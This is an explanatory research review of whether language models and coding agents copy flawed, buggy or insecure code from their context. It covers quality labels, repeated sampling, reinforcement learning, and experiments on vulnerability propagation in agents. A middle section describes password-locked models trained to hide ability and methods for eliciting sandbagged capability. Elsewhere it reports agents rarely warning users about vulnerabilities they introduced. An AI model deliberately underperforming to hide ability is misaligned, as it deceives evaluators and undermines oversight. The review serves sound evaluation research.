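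Cui and colleagues' labels could have this weakness, since a language model rated the documents by reading them. Higher scores on HumanEval and MBPP show that the ratings had some relation to correctness, but they may also have rewarded tidy code and clear explanations. Test results would be a better label, although someone has to write the tests first. A project's popularity is easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular function works. Evidence about which labels to choose is also limited. In *Bridging Generation and Training*, a review of 114 papers, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that few studies change one property of the training data while keeping everything else the same.

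Keskar and colleagues showed how easily a label can become tied to surface features. They used CTRL to rank the sources most likely to contain a given sentence. For "Global warming is a lie." the top source was a forum for unpopular opinions, followed by one for conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, the top source was a forum for simple explanations, followed by one for science. They warned that the model learns which statements are associated with which sources, not whether the statements are true.

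A marker for good text can also fail if the text after it encourages bad output. Korbak and colleagues tested this by putting the marker before prompts that another language model wrote to provoke bad output, building on its most successful prompts over ten rounds. On offensive text and personal information, the scores of the model trained on labelled text remained up to ten times better than the ordinary model's, but they got worse with each round and showed no sign of levelling off.

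The same test on Python code is harder to interpret, because Korbak and colleagues scored the prompt and the model's continuation together. A badly formatted prompt therefore counted against the model even if everything the model added was clean.

In these tests the marker also came before the hostile text. A marker placed between the poor code and the new function should work better, because it describes only what comes next. To test this, an experimenter could train a model on functions labelled according to test results, then repeat the Codex experiment with a "bad" label on each of the three buggy functions and a "good" label on the task. The labels on the buggy functions would need to be accurate. If the software marked everything in the file as good, the context would contain three examples of a "good" label followed by a bug, and the model might predict a fourth.

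## Recovering ability by fine-tuning and repeated sampling

Instead of changing the prompt or adding quality labels, a developer can sample many answers and keep a good one, or fine-tune the model briefly. These methods can recover much more ability than rewording the prompt, but they also need resources such as a way to recognise correct answers or a supply of good examples.

### A hundred attempts at each problem

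Chen and colleagues report in their summary that the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. The 72.3% given earlier comes from their detailed results.

The higher figure assumes that someone can tell which of the 100 programs is correct. Chen and colleagues compare this to an oracle that already knows the unit tests. A programmer who has written tests can use them to find a correct program, but one who only wants the editor to finish a function usually has no tests for it.

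"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" measures how much of the gain from repeated sampling remains without tests to pick the best program. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct, self-contained functions, solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when tests were used to pick the best of 100. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability per token instead raised the one-attempt score to 44.5%, only about a sixth of the possible gain. Picking by total log-probability could be slightly worse than picking at random, perhaps because longer programs have lower totals even when they are correct.

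The rise from 28.8% to 70.2% is not evidence of quality matching, because the HumanEval prompts contained no poor code to match, and a model that lacks the ability to solve a problem reliably will also succeed sometimes.

An experimenter could learn about quality matching by sampling repeatedly after both correct and faulty functions. In the example with careful and careless programmers, three buggy functions raise the predicted bug rate to 40%. Four attempts would then include at least one correct function 97% of the time, so faulty context would lower pass@1 a lot but barely change pass@100. If a gap remained at pass@100, it would mean that the faulty context had made some correct solutions very unlikely. Where the gap closes, generating a few extra attempts and testing them is an easy remedy.

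Codex-S, a version of Codex fine-tuned only on correct functions, scored 8.9 points higher than Codex on the first attempt. The fine-tuning may have shifted its predictions towards the kind of code careful authors write. But the functions were also self-contained, like the HumanEval problems, so the fine-tuning may have helped mainly by making the task familiar.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

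Developers now improve models' maths and programming skills mostly by reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Since the model learns only from its own attempts, it may be getting more reliable at what it could already do rather than learning anything new.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing pass@k before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

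A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first chance to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the base model solves both more than 98% of the time, while the trained model still solves only one.

A wrong line of reasoning can end in the right number, so lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. Programming problems gave similar curves, and passing a full set of unit tests by guessing is very hard. But the programming comparisons started from models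 that already had some post-training, so they don't show what a base model can do.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, which is what we would expect if training had only selected among solutions the base model already had. They checked only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, a method called distillation, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation can bring in solutions the base model would not have found.

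Other researchers replied that the training had been too short or the tasks too familiar. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes the ProRL experiment, in which prolonged training helped most on puzzles that the base model was bad at, such as those involving pictures made of letters. The paper's own experiment used a family of artificial puzzles designed to require new strategies, and its model solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages.

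In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) gave the clearest example of a new procedure. They trained a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". In pre-training it saw only single steps like these. It then had to reduce long strings to one letter within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

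On the two hardest levels, the pre-trained model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned to go straight from "bae" to "a". Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. After training, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for single steps, again within 16 attempts.

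These problems were hard only because of the length limit. With more tokens, the original models might have solved many of them one step at a time. Reinforcement learning added shortcuts built from steps the models already knew. That is more than choosing among finished solutions, but still some way from learning a wholly new skill.

### Favouring likely whole answers

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more likely, a better way of sampling might achieve the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by favouring answers that are likely as a whole. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a complete answer x, their method aims to draw answers in proportion to

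p(x)^α

Power sampling weights each answer by its probability raised to a power α. The experiments used α = 4, so an answer that is twice as likely as another gets 16 times its weight.

Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens each choice of token regardless of what can follow. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first beginning has a probability of 40% and leads to a single continuation. The second has a probability of 60% but leads to three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks the first beginning only about 16% of the time. Power sampling picks it 84% of the time, because the first beginning leads to the most likely complete answer.

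Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated revision:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the probabilities of the old and new versions, and usually keeps the likelier one. It sometimes keeps the other, so that the draws come out in the right proportions.
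4. After ten such revisions, the model moves on to the next block.

On competition maths, this used almost nine times as many tokens as writing each answer once. A variant, *Power-SMC* (2026), reached comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths (MATH500) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 21.3% |
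| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 58.5% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 73.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 13.4% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on maths and did better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. But Karan and Du used only maths problems for the reinforcement learning, so the HumanEval results don't compare power sampling with a model trained to program. Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, also accounts for about three quarters of Qwen's gains from power sampling.

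The method did less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried it on problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. It gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling or always taking the most likely token. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more answers got stuck in repetition.

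Power sampling, like a low temperature, could also make a model more likely to write buggy code when buggy functions earlier in the prompt have made a buggy answer the most likely one. Karan and Du used ordinary benchmark prompts, so their results don't show what happens when the prompt contains buggy code.

### The effect of an opening word

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026) got a similar gain with much less computation. They forced the base model Olmo-3-7B to begin each answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on competition maths rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. The same opening also improved its programming. When Qwen3-14B began with "Alright,", its accuracy on maths rose from 72% to 87%, but its score on the programming benchmark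 HumanEval hardly changed.

This effect comes from the training data. In the last part of Olmo's pre-training, 83% of the artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the training data and retrained the model. When they then made the model start with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data.

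The opening word conditions the model in the same way a quality label does. It is evidence about the kind of document the model is writing, though it contains no information about the problem. Reinforcement learning made the same openings more likely, so much of its benefit in these models came from selecting a better kind of document. But an opening word might help an older model much less, because a base model whose training data includes worked reasoning of this sort has some preparation that Codex lacked.

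Zhang and colleagues found that changing how the base model's answers began recovered only part of the gain from reinforcement learning on AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10.0% to 19.3%, while starting the base model's answers with "Alright" raised it to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

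Although the trained model supplied only a few tokens, the base model depended on them, and each one altered everything the base model wrote afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own first choice at the same points, the score was only 14.7%.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds, but recent experiments explain some of the conflicting results. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve in 256 attempts during training. Some problems became solvable for the first time, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. The total number of solvable problems can therefore stay flat or fall even while the model learns to solve new ones.

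*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) links this to the difficulty of the training problems. Models trained on a mixture of problems improved mainly on the easy ones. Hard problems did more to extend what a model could solve, but long training on them made it forget how to solve easier ones. This forgetting can hide the gains in maths and programming, where base models already do well. The gains are visible on unfamiliar kinds of task because there is little to forget.

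The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that precedes it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning mainly improved first attempts when the model had already trained on worked solutions to the same questions. When it started directly from a pre-trained model, it also improved pass@32. But 32 attempts is a weaker test than the hundreds used by Yue and colleagues, whose base models often overtook the reinforcement-trained ones only after more than 32.

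*Select and Improve* (2026) supports the view that reinforcement learning selects among strategies a model has already learned. Before reinforcement learning, some of its models learned to solve problems only by reasoning forwards, some only by reasoning backwards, and one learned to do either. On harder problems, the models that had learned one strategy stopped improving at 50% to 60%. The model that had learned both did better, because reinforcement learning could favour the strategy that suited each type of problem.

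For quality matching, whether the model uses a skill on its first attempt matters more than whether the skill is new. Reinforcement learning clearly helps with that on ordinary prompts. These studies didn't put faulty work in the prompt, so they don't show whether a trained model would keep its advantage on such prompts.

### Models locked with a password

Judging how well a method recovers latent ability is hard when nobody knows how much there is to recover. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by training models to hide a known amount of ability. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model.

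The result is a controlled version of quality matching, in which the password serves as the good context. Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the good answers without the password. Recovery can be measured as a share of the gap between the model's score without the password and its score with it.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, probably because a single letter contains much less information than a worked answer. Training on demonstrations in one subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

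When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often well below its own full ability, no matter how many demonstrations it was trained on. Even good demonstrations were not always enough. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a program, training on reference explanations left the locked model far below its full ability. With the password, it imitated another model that had learned the task partly by reinforcement learning, and that training had worked better than training on the reference explanations.

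Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training with rewards alone, for cases where people can recognise a good answer but not write one. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the model's ability to program and explain bugs. It worked much less well on maths, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solved the problems. It failed completely when the locked model had learned to produce random tokens.

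In these failures, the model produced no correct answers to reward. If one in 10,000 of a model's answers is correct, a batch of 640 has only about a 6% chance of containing a correct one. Even a single demonstration can overcome this by showing the model a kind of answer it would almost never have tried.

### Comparing the methods

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared more methods and strengthened the lock with circuit-breaking, which trains the model's internal activations, as well as its words, to differ when the password is missing. It tested the models on multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons and on programming problems.

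Fine-tuning worked best overall, followed by putting worked examples in the prompt and prefilling (writing the first words of the model's answer). Both of these prompting methods did fairly well on the multiple-choice questions, and combinations of methods did better still. Steering the model's activations did not work. On programming problems with the stronger lock, only fine-tuning and a related kind of training that discourages refusals succeeded.

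Steering also recovered about half of the strength that Karvonen's chess models lost after random moves, so its low rank here may depend on how the researchers hid the ability. Prefilling is still useful because it needs no training and no password. For that reason, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used it as a rough substitute for the unlocked model when searching for the parts of the network that hide the ability.

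A safety evaluator wants to know the most that a model could do, and a method that recovers some ability may still miss the rest. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what an evaluator must show before treating a fine-tuned model's score as an upper limit:

- If the model holds back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
- Holding back on the training tasks costs the model reward or raises its training loss.
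- Training then actually removes the behaviour.

The second condition fails when the model can do better than the people who write the demonstrations or grade the answers. It can also fail when the model works best with methods people don't use. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, so copying human work might have made them worse. The third condition can fail if the model needs more examples than the evaluator has.

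The article mainly covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. But it also lists imitation of humans as a reason a model might perform below its ability, and quality matching is a case of such imitation. Redwood Research argues that ordinary training tends to remove a habit that appears across many tasks. Quality matching should therefore be easier to remove than sandbagging on a few important tests, as long as the training includes prompts where the model matches poor work.

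### How artificial hiding differs from quality matching

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than whatever hides ability in an ordinary model. A locked model can follow one simple rule, whereas quality matching depends on many features of the context and varies by degree. The researchers also trained the strong model to do well at the task before hiding the skill, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to recover.

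One of their tests gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They trained small models to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the task normally and were then fine-tuned to have the lock, while others were trained with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small. A base model resembles the second group more, because it learns to match quality from the start of its training, but it learns this from far more varied text.

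In one respect, quality matching should be easier to undo than locking. A model that follows buggy code with more bugs still gets many functions right, so training with rewards would have correct answers to reinforce, while the locked models that failed to learn maths produced almost none.

Unlocking a password-locked model only requires making it behave as if the password were always there. The largest difference is that a faulty file still contains evidence of a careless author after training, so the demonstrations would probably have to show correct functions written below buggy ones. They would have to include several kinds of bug, and the test would have to use kinds that the model had not seen in training. Training on correct functions in clean files might instead raise scores on both clean and buggy files without narrowing the gap between them.

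## Coding agents working in flawed repositories

The Codex model of 2021 had no assistant training, so its response to buggy functions is weak evidence about the tools programmers use now. A coding agent is a language model with post-training and tools to search a repository (the files of a software project), edit the files and run the result. Much of what it reads is other people's code, some of it flawed. In tests from 2026, insecure code nearby led agents to write less secure code. There is much less evidence that it lowers the general quality of their work.

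### The same task beside secure and insecure code

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent for agents to the Codex experiment. They kept each task the same and changed only the security of other code in the repository.

In the first part, agents built 24 web applications in each of four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. Each new application went into a folder beside up to five finished ones that it did not depend on. The finished applications came in secure and insecure versions, and both worked correctly. The insecure versions had vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit, such as letting a visitor read files outside the intended folder. A new application counted as a success only if it passed its functional tests and withstood a set of prepared attacks.

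The second part used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C/C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Sun and colleagues removed code where the project once had a memory-safety bug and asked the agent to fill the gap from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project followed either a secure or an insecure pattern. The agent succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old bug no longer triggered it.

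One of these tasks came from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The agent had to build a file path by adding a two-byte identifier to the path of the parent folder. The project had two versions, and a similar function in another file checked the length first in only one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol read that function in both versions and wrote the check only in the version where that function did.

The agents were GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5, both running in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's current agent software, also called Codex. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did only the C/C++ tasks. The table shows how the share of correct and secure results changed when the prompt did not mention security or existing code.

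| Comparison | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications: insecure neighbours instead of none | −3.4 points | −4.5 (GLM 5.3) |
| Web applications: secure neighbours instead of none | +4.4 points | +9.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Web applications: insecure neighbours instead of secure ones | −7.8 points | −12.5 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| C/C++: insecure similar code instead of secure | −35.4 points | −49.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

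These figures are percentage points, although Sun and colleagues write them with a percent sign. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the C/C++ tasks fell from 91.0% to 42.0%, so the model lost more than half of its secure results.

The average loss beside insecure neighbours is only 3.4 points, or about ten of the 288 applications each agent wrote per condition. Chance could explain a loss of that size in a single agent, but all three agents did worse beside insecure neighbours and better beside secure ones. When the prompt told agents to follow the existing style, both effects also grew as the number of neighbours rose from one to five.

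The 35.4-point gap in C/C++ is much too large to be noise. It combines help from the secure code with harm from the insecure code. The agent needed the rest of the project to do the task, so the experiment had no version without similar code and can't separate the two effects. The gap is probably smaller in everyday programming, because Sun and colleagues picked places where the original programmers had made a mistake and where similar code existed elsewhere.

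Memorised code can't explain the gap, because any code an agent had memorised was available to it in both versions of a task. The projects are public, and GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the project's code in its written reasoning in 64% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its runs but had no network access. Reasoning didn't remove the effect either, although it removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task. All five models ran at medium reasoning effort or higher and still showed the gap.

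### Instructions about style and security

Sun and colleagues then tried three additions to the prompt: an instruction to follow the structure and style of the existing code, a warning ("Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it."), and a general reminder to follow security best practices.

The style instruction made the agents more sensitive to the code around them. In the C/C++ tasks, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings ranged from 25 to 49 points across the five agents without the instruction, and from 39 to 55 with it. In the web applications, GLM 5.3's loss beside insecure code rose from 4.5 to 9.0 points. This is awkward for programmers, who often ask agents to follow a project's conventions.

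The warning and the security reminder each narrowed the C/C++ gap for every agent, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. On web applications, the warning brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat, and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. All three agents also gained less from secure neighbours with the warning than with the style instruction, so the warning apparently led them to rely less on existing code, whether or not it was secure.

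The security reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42% to 68% in the C/C++ tasks with insecure surroundings. Its success rate in secure surroundings without the reminder was 91%, so the reminder recovered 26 of the 49 percentage points lost, or 53%. The comment in the Codex experiment recovered only a little. The reminder did not describe the bug or its location, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have had some ability that it was not using.

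The reminder also made it clear that the user wanted secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 32 points lower in insecure surroundings, because the reminder had raised its score in secure surroundings to 100%. The gap should have closed if the agent had copied insecure code only because it inferred that the user wanted consistency.

### Flaws that cannot apply to the new task

A model that infers that the code's author was careless should become less careful in general, while a model that copies should repeat only flaws that fit the new code. Sun and colleagues tested this by choosing neighbouring applications whose vulnerabilities did not apply to the new one. For example, the neighbour might be a service that turns text into banners and lets an attacker run commands on the server, while the new application is a mail-merge preview, tested for whether an attacker can plant a script in the page.

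These neighbours caused only small changes, which went in different directions for different agents, even with the style instruction, which had strengthened the effect of vulnerabilities that did apply. Sun and colleagues also tested neighbours that were insecure in only one way at a time, and agents mostly introduced the same class of vulnerability. The clearest increases were in poorly protected passwords, access to files outside the intended folder, and scripts planted in web pages.

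This is the best evidence so far that agents copy particular patterns instead of writing worse code in general. If they had inferred that the author was careless, some harm should have spread to the unrelated classes.

The test was not very sensitive, however. With the style instruction, GLM 5.3 lost 9 points when the vulnerabilities applied to the task. If the inapplicable ones did a third as much harm, the loss would be 3 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The neighbouring code was also a poor imitation of careless work. Two recent models wrote it, and Sun and colleagues repaired it until it passed every functional test, so apart from the security holes it may have looked like the work of a competent programmer. The test also didn't cover the C/C++ tasks, where the gap between secure and insecure surroundings was more than four times as large.

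### Recognising the flaw afterwards

The agents could often find the vulnerability they had just written. Sun and colleagues took insecure C/C++ results from GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and continued each conversation in two separate ways, once asking the agent to review its code for bugs and once asking why it had written the code that way.

On average, the agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of reviews, with little difference between agents (64.2% to 75.8%). General warnings and unrelated bugs did not count. In 76.5% of the explanations, the agents said they had followed other code with a similar vulnerability.

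The reviews suggest that the agents usually had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. But finding a bug when asked about bugs is easier than avoiding it while writing code. Sun and colleagues also asked only agents that had written vulnerable code, so it is unclear how often an agent would report the same bug in code that didn't have it. The improvement after a security reminder is better evidence of latent ability, because in that case the agent wrote secure code.

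The agents' explanations need similar caution, since a model can make up a plausible account of its choices afterwards. Here the explanations fit the experiment, where changing the other code changed what the agents wrote.

Unless asked for a review, the agents rarely mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of the cases where its code was vulnerable and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three never did. Sun and colleagues worry that each vulnerability added to a project this way becomes an example for the next one. They tested only one round of changes, so this long-term effect is still a prediction.

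### How often agents read insecure code

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a single insecure example more precisely. Its 145 tasks were built from real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. In each task, a model had to rewrite a missing piece of code so that it passed functional tests and withstood an attack.

For 74 of the tasks, the project contained code with the same weakness elsewhere. Yu and colleagues gave three models a context that already included the code needed to make the program safe, then inserted one of these insecure examples. The share of programs that worked but could be exploited rose by 6.3 percentage points. Irrelevant code of the same length, in the same position, raised it by only 0.6 points, so the insecure example probably didn't do harm just by making the prompt longer or more distracting.

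Models can copy good examples too. In one task, a model had to write part of a program that reads GIF images, and an image with a width of zero could make the program divide by zero. Other image readers in the project already had a check that rejected such images. GPT-5.4 reproduced this check every time it appeared in the context, and wrote exploitable code every time it did not.

Agents choose most of their own context, and they seldom look for security information. Yu and colleagues tracked how two agents, Claude Code and SWE-agent, searched the repositories. Of the searches, 9% used security terms and 71% were about what the code does. The agents read the relevant safety code in 27% to 36% of runs, and in 43% to 51% of runs on tasks with an insecure example.

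Agents that read an insecure example wrote working but exploitable code 61.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for those that did not. This comparison was not randomized, so harder tasks could explain part of the difference. The 6.3 points from the controlled test are a better estimate of the effect.

Removing every insecure example from the prompt would still leave most of the insecure code that models write. Across all the ways of choosing context that Yu and colleagues tried, only 19% of the exploitable programs closely resembled an insecure example in the prompt. When models were given only the file they were working on, just 12.6% of their programs were both correct and secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from real projects, found poor security in all 12 agent set-ups it tested.

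Code editors can also prompt a model with insecure code that the programmer no longer sees. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied editors that suggest a programmer's next change. The editors' prompts can contain recently viewed files and recent edits, including edits the programmer has undone. Someone who tries an insecure line and deletes it may then get a suggestion based on that line. In some scenarios, more than 70% of the suggestions contained exploitable patterns. Only 12.3% of the developers in the paper's survey said they explicitly checked the security of suggested code.

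### Untidy code that works

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) found no effect of code cleanliness on whether agents completed their tasks. They made six pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in how clean the code was. For three pairs, agents made a clean repository messier, for instance by duplicating logic and adding code that never runs. For the other three, agents tidied a messy one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version, for 660 trials.

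The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the cleaner repositories and 92.1% in the messier ones. It did use fewer resources in the cleaner code:

- it read 7.1% fewer tokens and wrote 8.5% fewer;
- it returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells code-analysis tools, and they used its product SonarQube to measure cleanliness. The company has an interest in showing that clean code matters, so the unchanged pass rate is more convincing than the token savings. The savings also varied widely between tasks. With six control tasks excluded, the agent read fewer tokens in the cleaner version of 16 tasks and more in the cleaner version of 11.

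If untidy code made the agent imitate a careless programmer, the agent should have written more bugs. Its pass rate was above 90%, so it could have fallen a long way. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that untidy code leads the agent to write faulty code, at least for this agent.

But the agent could run its code and fix mistakes before finishing, so the final pass rate may hide worse first drafts. Repairing them would use more tokens and take the agent back to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret these return visits as a sign of uncertainty about earlier edits. Their simpler explanation for some of the savings is that an agent can find a small, well-named function more easily than the right place in a function of several hundred lines.

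The study did not measure how clean the agent's own code was. The agent may have matched the quality of each repository in style, writing messier code in messier repositories, while still passing the same tests.

Two other studies link code quality to how AI tools perform, but neither tests quality matching. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to reorganise 5,000 short programs without changing what they do. Mid-sized models were 15% to 30% less likely to break programs that scored well on CodeHealth, a measure of how easy code is to understand. But complicated programs are harder to reorganise, whatever a model infers about who wrote them. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which developed CodeHealth. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that the same measure was associated with the number of tokens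 agents used to review 465 proposed changes.

### A test with no clear effect

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of security in AI programming tools, includes an experiment that seems to contradict the results on insecure code. The researchers took 200 C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities and gave six models either the vulnerable version or the patched one. The models had to write a function in the same programming style for a different problem in a different field. A judge model then looked for vulnerabilities in the new functions.

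The judge found vulnerabilities in 48.7% of the functions written after vulnerable code and 45.4% of those written after patched code. The difference was not statistically significant for any model. Asking the models to imitate the example more closely, including how it checked inputs, gave similar results. Wu and colleagues concluded that models do not readily pick up vulnerabilities from a single example.

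That conclusion is too strong. With 200 functions per condition, the margin of error for each model was about 10 points, and all six models did slightly worse after vulnerable code. Elsewhere in the review, language models were also mediocre at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones, with F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.66. If the judge was right 65% of the time about both kinds of function, it would flag 65% of the vulnerable functions and 35% of the safe ones, so a real difference of 10 points would appear as only 3.

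The task also gave the models few flaws they could copy. A missing length check in a function that reads network packets has no obvious counterpart in a function that solves an unrelated problem. This should have mattered less if the models were inferring that the author was careless, so the result is also weak evidence against a large general drop in standards.

### Task, measure and kind of flaw

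The experiments differ in what the agent or model had to write, how the researchers judged it, and what was wrong with the surrounding code.

| Experiment | Flaw in the context | New code | Measure | Effect of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, C/C++ | Insecure pattern in similar code | Missing part of the same project | Compiling, known attack | 35.4 points fewer successes |
| Sun and colleagues, web | Vulnerabilities that apply to the task | Separate application | Tests and attacks | 7.8 points fewer successes |
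| Sun and colleagues, web | Vulnerabilities that do not apply | Separate application | Tests and attacks | Small and inconsistent |
| Yu and colleagues | One insecure example | Missing part of the same project | Tests and attacks | 6.3 points more exploitable code |
| Wu and colleagues | One vulnerable function | Unrelated function | A model's judgement | 3.3 points more flagged code, not significant |
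| Trivedi and Schmitt | Untidy code that works | New feature | Functional tests | No loss |

The flaws did the most harm when they were in code that the agent had reason to use as a guide. To fill a gap in a C program, an agent has to learn how the project handles paths and buffers, most obviously by reading similar functions. It can write a separate web application without consulting the neighbouring code. But the effect sizes in the table are not directly comparable, partly because Yu and colleagues left the safe code in the context when they added the insecure example.

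The measure matters because a missing security check usually doesn't affect normal use, so an agent can leave the check out and still pass every functional test. Sun and colleagues might have found no effect if they had used only functional tests, and Trivedi and Schmitt might have found one if they had scanned the agent's code for untidiness.

This may also explain which part of the effect survives post-training. Developers often reward coding models for passing tests, so training should discourage models from imitating bugs that tests catch. It would do much less to discourage them from leaving out a security check, because that doesn't reduce the model's reward. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

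Flaws also differ in how plausible they look. *Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies code that is correct in one program but wrong in another. In the paper's example, a programmer needs to combine two status flags and finds a function that adds them with `+`. The correct operator is `|` (bitwise OR). Both operators give 3 when combining 1 and 2, but when combining 1 with itself, `+` gives 2 instead of 1.

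GPT-4o kept the `+`, giving it a probability of 100%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the operator with a blank, the model filled in `|`, and when they replaced it with the plainly wrong `-`, the model corrected it. The model could therefore find the right operator, but it failed to when the mistake was plausible. Across 3,683 plausible bugs like this one, the best of four models fixed only 52.5%. In these tasks the model was revising the flawed code itself, so a copied bug is closer to an overlooked mistake than to quality matching. But a missing length check is plausible in the same way, because the code around it looks complete.

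The agent experiments did not include ordinary code that runs but returns wrong answers, the kind of flaw used in the original Codex test. An experimenter could easily adapt the web tasks by planting such bugs in the neighbouring applications, leaving their security intact, and counting how many functional tests the new application fails. Only some of the planted bugs should be ones the agent could repeat in the new application, so that copying can be distinguished from a general drop in standards. The agent should also do the task both with and without permission to run its code, since it may use testing to fix many of its mistakes before anyone measures them.
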